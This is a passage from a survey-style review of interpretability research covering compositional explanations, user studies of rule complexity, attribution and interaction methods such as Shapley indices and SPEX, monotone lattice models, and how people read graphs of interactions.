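The researchers also tested whether the networks combine fillers with roles or store each pair as a separate unit. They left out certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, while fitting their formula, then tested it on inputs that contained those pairs. If the networks stored pairs separately, the formula could place the missing items only by chance, and with three of them it would be right one time in six. It did substantially better than chance for nearly all the networks. The exceptions were arithmetic in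 GPT-OSS and one of the letter tasks in a small network.

This is good evidence that the tested networks use systematic products of fillers and roles, at least for structured inputs like these. But the researchers had to propose the roles, and several related ways of binding would fit the same formula. They also didn't show how a network produces or reads these products. Compositional representations also don't guarantee that a network can handle new combinations. In earlier studies, networks trained on sentences in which "hedgehog" was only the subject often made mistakes when it became the object.

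### Agreement between the parts and the whole

Rules, phrases and circuits could all be tested by asking whether their parts have known meanings. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (Tull, Lorenz and colleagues, 2024) describes models with string diagrams, in which boxes stand for processes and wires carry information between them. An interpretation can give meanings to the structure, such as "this wire carries brightness", and to particular values, such as "0 is dark and 1 is bright". Every part of a decision tree has a meaning, but most boxes in the diagram of a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, have no known meaning.

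Gauderis and colleagues turn this into a consistency test. One route explains each component from its place in the diagram and combines the explanations. The other looks at what the components compute and describes that behaviour. Both routes must give the same result:

*I*<sub>structure</sub>(*part*) = *I*<sub>behaviour</sub>(what the part computes)

The combined labels must also match the behaviour of the whole model. Suppose a model has one part labelled "names the animal" and another labelled "names the colour". Together, the labels imply that the model names an animal and its colour. If tests show that the colour part ignores the picture's colours and answers "white" whenever the animal is a cat, the behavioural description would be "guesses the colour from the animal". This contradicts the colour part's label, so the explanation fails even if most cats in the test pictures are white.

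Agreement alone is too easy to achieve, since "a mathematical function" correctly describes every part. Gauderis and colleagues therefore also require enough detail to reconstruct what each part does, within a tolerance that the user sets. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, they prefer the shortest, measured in bits. Since the length of an explanation in human terms depends on the reader, they use an upper bound:

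length of the explanation ≤ length of the diagram + length of its parts + cost of interpreting the parts

The first two terms are calculated for a small model that turns 64 input numbers into scores for two animals and two colours. Each of the model's parameters counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire counts as 16.

| Version of the model | Boxes and wires | Numbers in the parts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
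| A single box | 3 × 16 = 48 bits | 256 × 8 = 2,048 bits | 2,096 bits |
| Two parts, with the colour part also reading the animal part's signal | 10 × 16 = 160 bits | 208 × 8 = 1,664 bits | 1,824 bits |
| Two separate parts | 9 × 16 = 144 bits | 200 × 8 = 1,600 bits | 1,744 bits |

Splitting the single box into parts adds bits for the wiring but saves more bits on the numbers inside. Removing the connection to the colour part saves another 80 bits. This simplification is legitimate only if the colour part wasn't using that connection, because the behaviour has to stay the same.

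A shorter description can be harder to understand, for example if it replaces several familiar parts with one unfamiliar one. Gauderis and colleagues prove that shortening a model's description improves their bound only if the bits saved outweigh any added difficulty in interpreting the parts. To account for this difficulty, they assign shorter codes to structures they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. The paper reports no user study testing whether people do understand these structures better.

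It also reports no experiment on a trained network. The animal example is a hand calculation that measures description length in a deliberately simple way, so it doesn't show that a computer could find such a division in a language model or that the result would be useful. Gauderis and colleagues suggest automating the search with networks built from tensors, which are large tables of numbers that computers can split into smaller ones. They acknowledge that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a poor model of a person. Tull and colleagues also leave open how a model could learn a meaningful structure from data.

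## How many units and definitions people can work with

Description length doesn't measure how long a person takes to use an explanation or how often they make mistakes with it. Some designers have instead taken a limit from Miller's work on short-term memory. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) mentions an early program for chess endgames that allowed only 7 ± 2 clauses in a definition.

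Miller's limit applies to items that a person has to remember. Someone with an explanation in front of them can look back at it, so they may manage more than seven units, but looking back takes time. Experiments can measure how long people take and how many mistakes they make.

### Rules about aliens

Lage and colleagues ran six experiments in which people worked with decision sets. Participants read that a machine learning system had produced the rules, although the researchers had written them by hand. In three experiments the rules recommended meals to aliens, and in the other three they recommended medicines. Nobody knows what aliens eat, so participants had to rely on the rules. For each question they saw three facts about an alien and did one of three tasks:

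- **Simulation:** choose a recommendation that follows from the rules.
- **Verification:** decide whether a suggested recommendation agrees with the rules.
- **Counterfactual:** decide whether the answer to the verification question would change if one of the three facts were different.

In each domain, one experiment varied the size of the decision set, which had 2, 5 or 10 lines and 2 or 5 terms in each output. Another varied the number of newly defined concepts (1, 3 or 5) and whether the researchers named them in separate definitions or wrote them out in full wherever a rule needed them. The last varied how often the facts about the alien appeared in the rules, from 2 to 5 times.

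The researchers recruited 900 people online but analysed data from only 367. They excluded six for taking more than five minutes over a single question, and the rest for failing the practice questions. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the explanation | Added seconds in the two domains | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| One more concept | 6.0 and 5.9 | In both |
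| Naming the concepts separately | 13.0 and 7.9 | In both |
| One more line | 1.2 and 1.0 | In one |
| One more term in each output | 2.4 and 1.6 | In one |
| One more repetition of the facts | 1.9 and 0.9 | In neither |

Size had a significant effect in the recipe domain according to the paper's text, but in the medicine domain according to its table. The text and table disagree in the same way in three other places, so one of them probably has the domains swapped. This also makes it unclear which domain had the 13-second delay.

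At these rates, going from one concept to five adds about 24 seconds, and going from two lines to ten adds about 9 seconds. A concept may add more time than a line partly because participants needed every concept to answer a question but could skip lines that didn't apply to the alien.

None of the changes had a significant effect on accuracy, though people took longer to use ten-line explanations than two-line ones. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second, which probably encouraged people to take the time they needed. In pilot studies, people under time pressure made many more mistakes. Lage and colleagues expect that the explanations that took longer would also produce more errors under a time limit. This would matter for a doctor who has to decide quickly at the bedside.

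The result for repeated terms is useful to people who design rule learners. Lakkaraju and colleagues' decision sets, for example, penalise overlap between rules, which reduces repetition. Lage and colleagues suggest that designers should worry more about length and new concepts than about repetition. But a repeated term was estimated to add about as much response time as a line, and each analysis included only 52 to 70 people, so the experiments don't rule out a delay of a few seconds.

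Counterfactual questions took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions, and people generally got fewer of them right. Participants probably had to work out what the rules recommended before they could consider a change. The kinds of complexity had similar relative effects in all three tasks. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a peer-reviewed account of the same experiments, therefore suggests that future studies could save money by using only the simulation task.

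They also consider replacing timed tests with ratings, since participants rated the slower explanations harder to use. However, participants earned a flat $3 for a session that averaged about 19 minutes. Slower explanations reduced their hourly pay, which may have influenced the ratings.

### Why naming a concept slowed people down

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) suggested in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that abstractions such as newly defined units can limit how much a person has to process at one time. Lage and colleagues therefore expected people to answer faster when concepts had names, but people answered more slowly in both domains. This is evidence against the hypothesis, because the two versions expressed the same logic and differed only in whether the concepts had separate definitions.

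Lage and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Separate definitions may make it harder to scan the rules for relevant facts, or people may prefer working through one long line to two short ones. A reader who sees "windy" in a rule has to find its definition, check whether it fits the alien, and return to the rule.

The extra lines explain only part of the delay. Each definition adds a line, and the decision sets had three concepts on average. At the rate in the table, three lines would add about 3 seconds, but the observed delay was 8 to 13 seconds.

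A definition also has to be reused before it saves any reading. The table counts the terms a reader would see for a concept that combines two conditions, as "windy" does.

| Times the rules use the concept | Written out in full | Defined once and named |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 13 |

In the experiments, a named concept appeared only twice in the rules, so naming a short concept would have saved no space. The researchers also shuffled the terms between questions to prevent memorisation, so participants could not become as familiar with a concept as a clinician is with "developmental disorder".

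The experiments show that unfamiliar concepts with few uses slow down people who want to finish quickly. They don't show whether a familiar concept, or one that appears in twenty rules, would do the same. More than half of the recruits failed the practice questions or took too long, so the results come from people who are fairly good at logic. Lage and colleagues recommend testing concepts that are more familiar and concepts that are used more often, and connecting such tests to real tasks such as finding a model's errors.

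### Family trees with and without "parent"

Researchers in inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, have tested people on familiar concepts. They call a relation that the learning program defines for itself an invented predicate. In one experiment, 78 cognitive science students with some training in logic programming read rules for four family relations, including "grandfather" and "great-grandparent". The rules didn't name the relation they defined. For each one, the students answered seven questions about who was related to whom in a family tree.

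Some versions of the rules used an extra relation equivalent to "parent". Without it, a definition needs a separate rule for every combination of mothers and fathers, so how much "parent" shortens the rules depends on the relation being defined.

| Relation | Rules without "parent" | Rules with "parent", including its definition |
|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 | 3 |
| Grandparent | 4 | 3 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 | 3 |

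The extra relation did not help in general. The best evidence for it came from great-grandparents, where it saves the most rules. When the rules used meaningless labels instead of "mother" and "father", and students did not have to name the relation first, they answered about 1.6 more questions correctly with the extra relation. This difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

Students understood rules about "mother" and "father" better than the same rules with meaningless labels. Those who could name the relation that the rules described also answered more questions correctly, perhaps because recognising "grandparent" let them use what they already knew. But students who understood the rules well would also have found the name more easily. Asking students to think of a name before answering did not improve their scores.

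*On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) also discusses the failure of naming prompts, but still considers structured rules crucial for people to accept learned models in complex fields. It notes that rule learners usually produce flat lists and that no system at the time could learn deeply structured rules for realistic problems. Researchers therefore could not test intermediate concepts in large explanations, where those concepts might save the most work.

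A second experiment tested whether people could use rules they couldn't discover themselves. It disguised the grandparent problem as imaginary chemistry. Of 22 students who tried to work out the rules from examples, only one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.8 out of seven questions correctly. After reading the four rules a program had learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.2 on a similar test. Practice probably explains little of the improvement, since another 21 students who saw the rules straight away averaged 4.3, not significantly different from 5.2.

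### Explanations that make people worse

Ai and colleagues looked for cases where learned rules do harm. Their participants played a game that is equivalent to noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take turns occupying cells on islands and win by holding three cells on one island or three of the same resource. Participants had to choose the better of two highlighted moves, and some studied explanations based on rules that a program had learned.

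The researchers proposed that an explanation helps only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits. One is on the complexity of the rules, and the other is on how much a person has to keep track of while applying them. A short rule can exceed the second limit. In noughts and crosses, two learned strategies for winning in two moves can be put like this:

- Make a move after which no reply can stop you from winning on your next turn.
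- Make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none.

A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. With four empty squares left, the first strategy requires a player to imagine four replies and look for a winning answer to each, while the second requires only counting the pairs on the board. Two pairs are enough to win because the opponent can block only one.

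People who studied explanations within the window played significantly better than people who learned without help, while those who studied explanations outside it played significantly worse. Ai and colleagues conclude that only short rules that are simple to apply can help.

The concept of a pair may be useful because it saves people from searching through possible replies. "Windy" replaces only a short phrase, and the reader still has to check the conditions it stands for. This could explain why the first concept helps people and the second slows them down, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

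*Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) restates the first limit in terms of learning, conjecturing that learned rules harm understanding when a person has to search through more possible rules than working memory can handle. It also compares people's reuse of earlier concepts to adding definitions to what a program already knows. On this view, how much effort a concept takes depends on whether the person has already learned it. Rewording an explanation may not remove these limits. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) concludes that explanations written by language models are not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, in which the learner chooses which examples to ask about.

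### Conflicting results on size

Experiments with other kinds of model have had mixed results on whether short explanations are better. Lage and colleagues report that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2017) varied the size and transparency of models that predict house prices. People found it harder to accurately simulate models that were larger or whose workings they couldn't see. But two other studies that Lage and colleagues cite found that larger models can sometimes be easier to interpret. In a study of a recommendation system, people needed fairly complete explanations to form an accurate idea of how it worked.

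The studies measure different things. A person can quickly calculate the output of a two-term model but may learn little about a complicated system from a two-term summary of it. However, in a study of clinical decision support, overly detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, prevented this overreliance but reduced trust.

People who can simulate a model may still miss its mistakes. *CoAX* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) cites a finding by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that explanations can make people worse at detecting a model's errors.

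### What people do with five attributions

Response times show that extra units take effort, but not how people use them. Bin Rawshan and colleagues asked 20 students to think aloud while predicting a model's output for cases with five attributes, such as the alcohol content and pH of a wine. The students worked with two of three displays: no explanation, the importance of each attribute, or signed attributions showing which label each attribute supported.

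The students did not use even five attributes. Without an explanation, they picked out a few that seemed to matter and ignored the rest. When shown signed attributions, they all compared the total support for each label, often looking only at the longest bars.

The importance scores had no signs, and students used them in three ways. Some looked at the most important attributes and recalled earlier cases with similar values. Others guessed which label each attribute supported and added up the scores. A third group looked for patterns in the scores alone, such as "vinegar matters more than alcohol, so it must be type 1". This last strategy is unreliable because an attribute's importance depends on its value. Both displays contained five units, but people had more to work out when the signs were left out.

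The researchers then tested 335 people online. In each of two sessions, participants practised on 10 cases and predicted the output for 18 cases with their explanation and 18 without it. In general, signed attributions led to significantly more correct predictions than no explanation, and slightly more than importance scores. People who had practised with either kind of explanation also did better after it was taken away than people who had never seen one.

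### Simulated users

CoAX is a computer model of this reasoning. When a simulated user relies on memory, each remembered case *x′* counts towards the answer for a new case *x* with the weight

*S*(*x*, *x′*) = exp(−*α* *d*(*x*, *x′*) + *A*), where *A* = −0.5 ln(Δ*t*)

Here *d* is the difference between the new case and the old one, *α* is the user's sensitivity to differences, and Δ*t* is the time since the user saw the old case. A case four times as old counts half as much. If *α* is 1, an old case labelled "high quality" with a difference of 1 and an age of 1 has a weight of 0.37. An old case labelled "low quality" that is identical to the new one and has an age of 4 has a weight of 0.5. The user answers "low quality" with a probability of 0.5/0.87, or about 58%. Cases that have faded below a threshold don't count at all.

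The strategies differ in which attributes the simulated user includes in the comparison. With signed attributions, the simulated user adds up the numbers instead of comparing. Bin Rawshan and colleagues matched these strategies to the online participants' answers and estimated that participants ignored the explanation in 22 to 35% of sessions with importance scores, depending on the dataset.

CoAX predicted people's answers better than three standard machine learning models did. For signed attributions, its average error (negative log-likelihood) was 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the best of the three, a small neural network. But CoAX has parameters that researchers adjust for each person, which makes a close fit easier. On a score that penalises such parameters, the neural network did better (21.3 against 25.7, where lower is better). The students' own descriptions are therefore stronger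 evidence for the adding strategy than the model's fit is.

The researchers also used CoAX to predict the effect of showing one to nine attributes. Without an explanation, the simulated users became less accurate as the number of attributes grew. Importance scores reduced this decline, and accuracy rose when the users had signed attributions.

The rise with signed attributions depends partly on how CoAX works. A simulated user who adds attributions can add any number of them, while the students often looked only at the longest bars. The model therefore leaves out one way a long list could overload a person. Bin Rawshan and colleagues present the result as a hypothesis to test on people.

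## Whether the effects of units can be described separately

Students in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study read signed attributions by adding up the bars for each label. Additive explanations encourage this reading because they give each unit one number and the numbers sum to the output. A reader can consider each unit without thinking about combinations. The objection is that many models aren't additive, and if two inputs act together, a separate number for each can misdescribe both.

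### Two models with the same credits

Suppose two models score the sentiment of film reviews, with positive numbers for praise. The table shows their scores for a review with and without the words "not" and "bad".

| Words present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| "bad" only | −0.6 | 0 |
| "not bad" | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the first model, "bad" alone lowers the score and "not" reverses its effect. The second model's score depends only on "not".

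The Shapley value averages a word's effect over the orders in which the words could be added. In the first model, "not" changes the score by −0.2 if it comes first and by +1.0 if it comes after "bad", so its credit is 0.4. "Bad" changes the score by −0.6 if it comes first and by +0.6 if it comes second, so its credit is 0. The second model gives the same credits, 0.4 and 0, although it works quite differently. The interaction separates them:

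interaction = score with both − score with "not" − score with "bad" + score with neither

This is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2 for the first model and 0.4 − 0.4 − 0 + 0 = 0 for the second.

Researchers often measure how well an explanation describes a model by using it to predict the scores of altered inputs:

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

For the first model, the credits predict 0.4 for "not" alone and 0 for "bad" alone. Both predictions are wrong by 0.6, which gives an *R*² of −0.38, worse than guessing the average score every time. The best additive description has an *R*² of only 0.31, and it predicts 0.1 for "not bad" instead of the true 0.4. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) note in *ProxySPEX* that Shapley credits also had a negative *R*² in earlier tests on language models.

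The problem also occurs with real models. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier reading the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". Methods that score each word separately mark both "never" and "fails" as favourable, although the praise comes from the two words together.

### Turning an interaction into a unit

An analyst can make the effects add up again by treating the phrase "not bad" as a third unit. In the first model, "not" then contributes −0.2, "bad" −0.6 and the phrase +1.2, for a total of 0.4. These numbers give the right score in every row of the table, since the phrase is present only when both words are. If the analyst instead treats "not bad" as the only unit, it contributes 0.4 and there is no interaction to report.

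How much interaction a model has therefore depends on the choice of units, since interactions within a large unit have to be explained once it is split into smaller ones. The same choice arises inside a network, where a dictionary can have a single latent for "blue square" or describe the combination as an interaction between two latents. *PolySAE* (2026) does the latter by adding terms for pairs and triples of latents to a sparse autoencoder's decoder. In one of its examples, latents for "coffee" and "star" together produce a meaning related to Starbucks. The strength of the pair terms barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two latents occurred together, so the terms don't just record common word pairs.

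### Additive models with pairwise terms

Some models are additive by design. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the standard form of a generalized additive model:

*g*(*E*[*y*]) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *f*<sub>1</sub>(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *f<sub>p</sub>*(*x<sub>p</sub>*)

Here *E*[*y*] is the predicted average or probability, and each *f* is a function of one input. The functions can be curved, so a patient's risk can be high at both very low and very high body temperatures. One graph per input shows everything the model has learned.

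The function *g* sets the scale on which the effects add up. For a yes-or-no outcome, it usually converts the probability to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose a patient with neither of two symptoms has log-odds of −2, and each symptom adds 1. The probability is 12% with neither symptom, 27% with one and 50% with both. There is no interaction on the log-odds scale. In percentages, each symptom alone adds 15 points but both together add 38, an interaction of 8 points, so a reader who thinks in percentages still can't just add the effects.

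*Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* (Lou, Caruana and colleagues, 2013) cites evidence that users can interpret additive models, but finds them significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. It proposes adding a small number of terms *f<sub>ij</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*, *x<sub>j</sub>*), each depending on two inputs. A heatmap can show such a term, where a curve can't, by putting one input along each side and using colour for the effect.

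A model can predict almost as well with only a few of the possible pairs. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) predicted deaths in intensive care from 34 measurements, which form 561 pairs. They scored models by the chance of ranking a patient who died above one who survived. Keeping only 34 of the pairs lowered this score from 0.852 to 0.850. Logistic regression, which adds up straight-line effects, scored 0.794 on the same measurements, though part of that gap comes from the curved effects of single measurements rather than from the pairs.

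The best-known argument for such models is a case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). A model trained on hospital records had learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia, which contradicts medical evidence. The usual explanation is that hospitals treated these patients more intensively, so more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have sent away patients who needed that treatment. In an additive model, a doctor can see the effect of asthma in its own graph and remove it. But if the model also has a pairwise term for asthma and age, deleting the asthma graph leaves part of the effect in place.

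The graphs of a model with pairwise terms are also not unique. The first sentiment model could start from 0, count "not" as −0.2 and "bad" as −0.6, and have a pair term of +1.2 when both words are present. It could also start from −0.1, count "not" as +0.2 when present and −0.2 when absent, and have a pair term of +0.3 when both words or neither are present and −0.3 otherwise. All four scores are the same, but "bad" has no effect of its own in the second version. Researchers choose among such versions by "purification", which moves everything a one-input graph can express out of the pair terms. *NODE-GAM* (2021), which builds additive models from neural networks, cites an algorithm for it. The result depends on how common each combination of inputs is, so the same model can have different purified graphs for two groups of patients.

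### Interaction indices

With more than two units, the interaction between a pair may depend on which other units are present. The Shapley interaction index averages over these possibilities:

*I<sub>ij</sub>* = Σ<sub>*S*</sub> [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 2)! / (*M* − 1)! ] · [ *v*(*S* with *i* and *j*) − *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S* with *j*) + *v*(*S*) ]

As in the Shapley value, *M* is the number of units and *v*(*S*) is the output when only the units in *S* are known. The sum runs over every set *S* that contains neither *i* nor *j*. The second bracket calculates the interaction between *i* and *j* in the same way as for "not" and "bad" above, and the first bracket is its weight in the average. The Banzhaf interaction index averages the same interactions but gives every set *S* equal weight.

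The Shapley interaction index doesn't restore the sum. For "not bad", the credits of 0.4 and 0 and the interaction of 1.2 add up to 1.6, because the two credits already include the interaction, half each. Kang and colleagues compare their method with three indices that divide the output differently when an analyst allows only single units and pairs:

- **Shapley–Taylor** gives a single unit only the effect it has when no other unit is present, and shares the rest of the output among the pairs.
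- **Faith-Shap** finds the single and pair terms that best predict the output for all combinations of units, and requires them to be exact when all units or none are present.
- **Faith-Banzhaf** also looks for the best prediction, but it gives all combinations equal weight and doesn't require exactness for any of them.

They can disagree even in a simple case. Take the model that outputs 1 only if "Catal", "onia" and "continent" are all present.

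| Index | Each token | Each pair | Sum of all terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Faith-Shap | −1/6 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | −1/4 | 1/2 | 0.875, including a constant of 0.125 |

The indices disagree because the model has a single three-way interaction, which each index has to express using terms for fewer units. If the analyst allows terms for three units, the last three indices all assign 1 to the triple and 0 to everything else. Faith-Shap's −1/6 for "Catal" does not mean that the token lowers the output, since no token ever does.

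### Searching for the interactions that matter

The number of possible interactions grows very quickly.

| Inputs | Pairs | Sets of three | Sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 15,504 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 161,700 | about 75 million |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | about 166 million | about 8 trillion |

Methods that calculate every interaction up to a chosen size become impractical beyond about 20 inputs, and many sentences have more words than that. Newer methods rely on sparsity, meaning that only a few interactions are large. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) measured interactions in language models and found that the vast majority were close to zero.

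SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, searches for the large ones without listing the rest. It describes the model's output by a Fourier transform:

*f*(*S*) = Σ<sub>*T*</sub> (−1)<sup>|*T* ∩ *S*|</sup> *F*(*T*)

Here *S* is the set of words that remain visible, and every set of words *T* has a coefficient *F*(*T*). Each coefficient is added if an even number of its words are visible and subtracted if the number is odd. For the first sentiment model, the coefficient of the pair is 0.3, the same number as in the second set of graphs above. The search works as follows:

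1. SPEX masks words in patterns that sort all the coefficients into 256 groups. The model's outputs reveal the total for each group but not the separate coefficients.
2. If few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient, which makes up nearly the whole total.
3. To find out which words it belongs to, SPEX repeats the runs with some words switched, so that visible ones become masked and masked ones visible. The total changes sign if the interaction contains an odd number of the switched words.
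4. SPEX subtracts the coefficients it has identified from the other groups they fall into, which can expose further ones, and repeats the search.

Switching only "never" would reverse the sign for the pair "never" and "fails", but switching both words, or only "acting", would not. Kang and colleagues choose which words to switch using an error-correcting code of the kind used in data transmission, so a few unreliable signs don't spoil the result.

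SPEX needs about 20,000 runs of the model to find interactions of up to five units in an input of 100 units. Kang and colleagues applied it to inputs of about 1,000 units. On long inputs, it predicted the output of masked texts up to 20% better than methods that credit each unit separately. One question required facts from three of 128 sentences, and SPEX ranked those three together as the most important three-way interaction.

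In another test, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered a changed version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people. It wrongly rejected the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time. Shapley credits attributed the error to the word "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

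Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using another regularity, that when a large set of words interacts, its subsets usually do too. For 20 film reviews and captioned images, dropping one unit from a set with one of the largest coefficients gave another such set more than 80% of the time. Their method, ProxySPEX, masks words at random and trains boosted trees to imitate the model's output. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the previous ones. They learn nested interactions well, and an algorithm can extract the Fourier coefficients directly from them.

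ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the model runs. Across four datasets, including reviews of 256 to 512 words, it predicted the model's outputs on masked inputs about 15 to 25% better than a sparse additive model. ProxySPEX kept improving with more runs after the additive model had stopped, which is good evidence that the additive model's remaining error came from interactions.

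*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) corrects for errors in the imitation, meaning the real model's outputs minus the imitation's. The interaction in the real model equals the interaction in the imitation plus the interaction in the errors. If the interaction between "not" and "bad" is 1.0 in the imitation and 0.2 in the errors, it is 1.2 in the real model. The correction is an estimate, because the analyst knows the errors only for the combinations the real model has run on.

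These methods make the calculation feasible, but the results are still hard to read. ProxySPEX needed about 200 coefficients to keep its accuracy, and participants in Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study didn't use even five attributions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reading through interactions by hand can be slow, and they warn that SPEX can fail when a model's interactions aren't sparse. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions the comparison with human judgement, because the human annotators only marked relevant items in a flat list. The match with their annotations shows that SPEX found the right sentences, but not that people think of those sentences as interacting.

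### Monotone models

A designer can also allow interactions but restrict them by making the model monotone in an input, so that raising that input never lowers the output. Maya Gupta and colleagues describe how to build such models in *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015), which Doshi-Velez and Kim cite on this factor. Their model, called a lattice, stores a table of outputs for the extreme values of the inputs and interpolates to get all other outputs.

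Suppose a bank rescales income and savings so that each runs from 0 to 1.

| | Low savings (0) | High savings (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Low income (0) | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| High income (1) | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An applicant with an income of 0.5 and savings of 1 gets a score halfway between 0.4 and 0.9, or 0.65. The model is monotone in income because the score rises down both columns. It also has an interaction of 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.2, since income adds 0.3 for people with low savings and 0.5 for people with high savings.

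With more inputs, training has to keep every such pair of entries in order. A table for *D* inputs has 2<sup>*D*</sup> entries, which is 1,024 for ten inputs and about a million for twenty, so a single table can't cover many inputs. Gupta and colleagues found that monotone lattices were about as accurate as random forests, which average many decision trees and don't have to be monotone.

If a bank's model is monotonic in income, the bank can tell a rejected applicant that a higher income won't lower her score as long as her other inputs stay the same, without describing the effects of those inputs. This may be all she needs to know, but the guarantee doesn't hold if her savings fall while her income rises.

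The constraint is wrong when an effect really changes direction. Both low and high body temperatures are dangerous, so a model that is monotone in temperature must get one of them wrong. The word "not" lowers the first sentiment model's score by itself and raises it next to "bad", so no monotone model can reproduce those scores. The choice is harder for asthma, because requiring that asthma never lower the predicted risk would have made the pneumonia model fit its hospital records less well but made it a safer guide to who needs treatment. Choosing the constraint requires knowing how the model will be used as well as what the data contains.

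### Which functions and displays people understand

When discussing which functions people find natural, Doshi-Velez and Kim cited two studies of how people learn functions. In *The Human Kernel* (2015), Andrew Wilson and colleagues analyse experiments in which a person sees some points on a graph and predicts others. They treat the predictions as random draws from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, and infer its kernel, which specifies how closely the outputs at two inputs should be related. A kernel might favour smooth curves or repeating ones, for example, so the inferred kernel describes what kind of function people expect.

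The other study, by Eric Schulz and colleagues (2016), found that people preferred to continue curves in ways that combined simple patterns, such as a straight line and a wave. This supports the idea that some functions are more natural than others. But these experiments used curves with a single input, so they are more relevant to the separate graphs of an additive model than to its pair terms.

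Few studies have directly tested whether people understand displays of interactions in a model. In one, Hegselmann and colleagues showed twelve hospital doctors eight graphs from the intensive care model, four with one input and four with two. The doctors judged whether statements such as "A respiratory rate above 15 breaths per minute is associated with an increasing risk" were true. They were right 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and typically felt certain that they understood the graphs. Complicated shapes and weak effects made the graphs harder to interpret. The doctors also disagreed about which graphs contradicted medical knowledge and should be removed, which weakens the case for relying on such reviews to catch problems like the asthma effect.

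The 83% covers both kinds of graph, so it doesn't show how well doctors understood interactions. Each question also dealt with only one graph, so doctors didn't have to combine graphs to predict a patient's risk.

A smaller study, *FINCH* (Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke, 2025), had a less encouraging result. It presents a tool that shows how a prediction changes as the user adds conditions. For example, the tool draws a curve of predicted bicycle rentals by hour, then redraws it for weekends, then for weekends in winter. An optional view separates winter's overall effect from its interaction with the other conditions. A dotted line shows where the curve would be if winter only lowered it by a constant amount, and the gap between this line and the actual curve is the interaction. Predicted winter rentals are especially low in the morning but slightly higher in the evening than the constant shift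 alone would give.

Five people with extensive experience in machine learning tried FINCH. All five understood the redrawn curves, some with help, but all struggled with the interaction view, and only three eventually felt they understood it. FINCH calculates the curves from real cases that resemble the one at hand, and the winter cases may differ from the others in more than the season. A gap between the lines therefore does not necessarily mean there is an interaction in the model.

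People without training may not suspect that interactions exist. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about a neural network that scored credit applications. One display showed how an applicant's score would change as one feature changed while the rest stayed fixed. All nine assumed they could add the changes from separate curves, which works only if the features don't interact. In the first sentiment model, removing "not" from "not bad" lowers the score by 1.0 and removing "bad" lowers it by 0.6. Adding these changes predicts a score of −1.2 for a review with neither word, but the real score is 0. In a later experiment with 316 people, a chatbot that explained what a display could not show helped participants recognise unsupported conclusions, so a warning about interactions might help too.

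Psychologists have more evidence on how well people read graphs of experimental results. These graphs often show two factors and four averages, like the "not bad" table. In a line graph, one factor runs along the bottom, each line stands for a value of the other, and lines that aren't parallel indicate an interaction. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *The Effect of Gestalt Laws of Perceptual Organization*, describe their earlier experiment with 29 university staff and students. Of those who saw line graphs, 39% misread them or couldn't interpret them at all, most often because they ignored the factor along the bottom. Nobody who saw the same numbers in bar graphs did this badly.

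A new experiment with undergraduates also found significantly more failures with line graphs, and one of two redesigns reduced them. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* (Peebles and Ali, 2015) found no such difference among experts. A display of interactions may therefore work for the researchers who design it but fail for the people it is meant to inform.

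## Where uncertainty enters an explanation and how it is calculated

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a 70% chance of repaying. The explanation credits +0.2 to her income and −0.1 to "unstable finances", a concept the model calculates from her account history. She could doubt the prediction, the credits or the concept's label, even though the credits look exact whether shown as numbers, bars or points on a graph.

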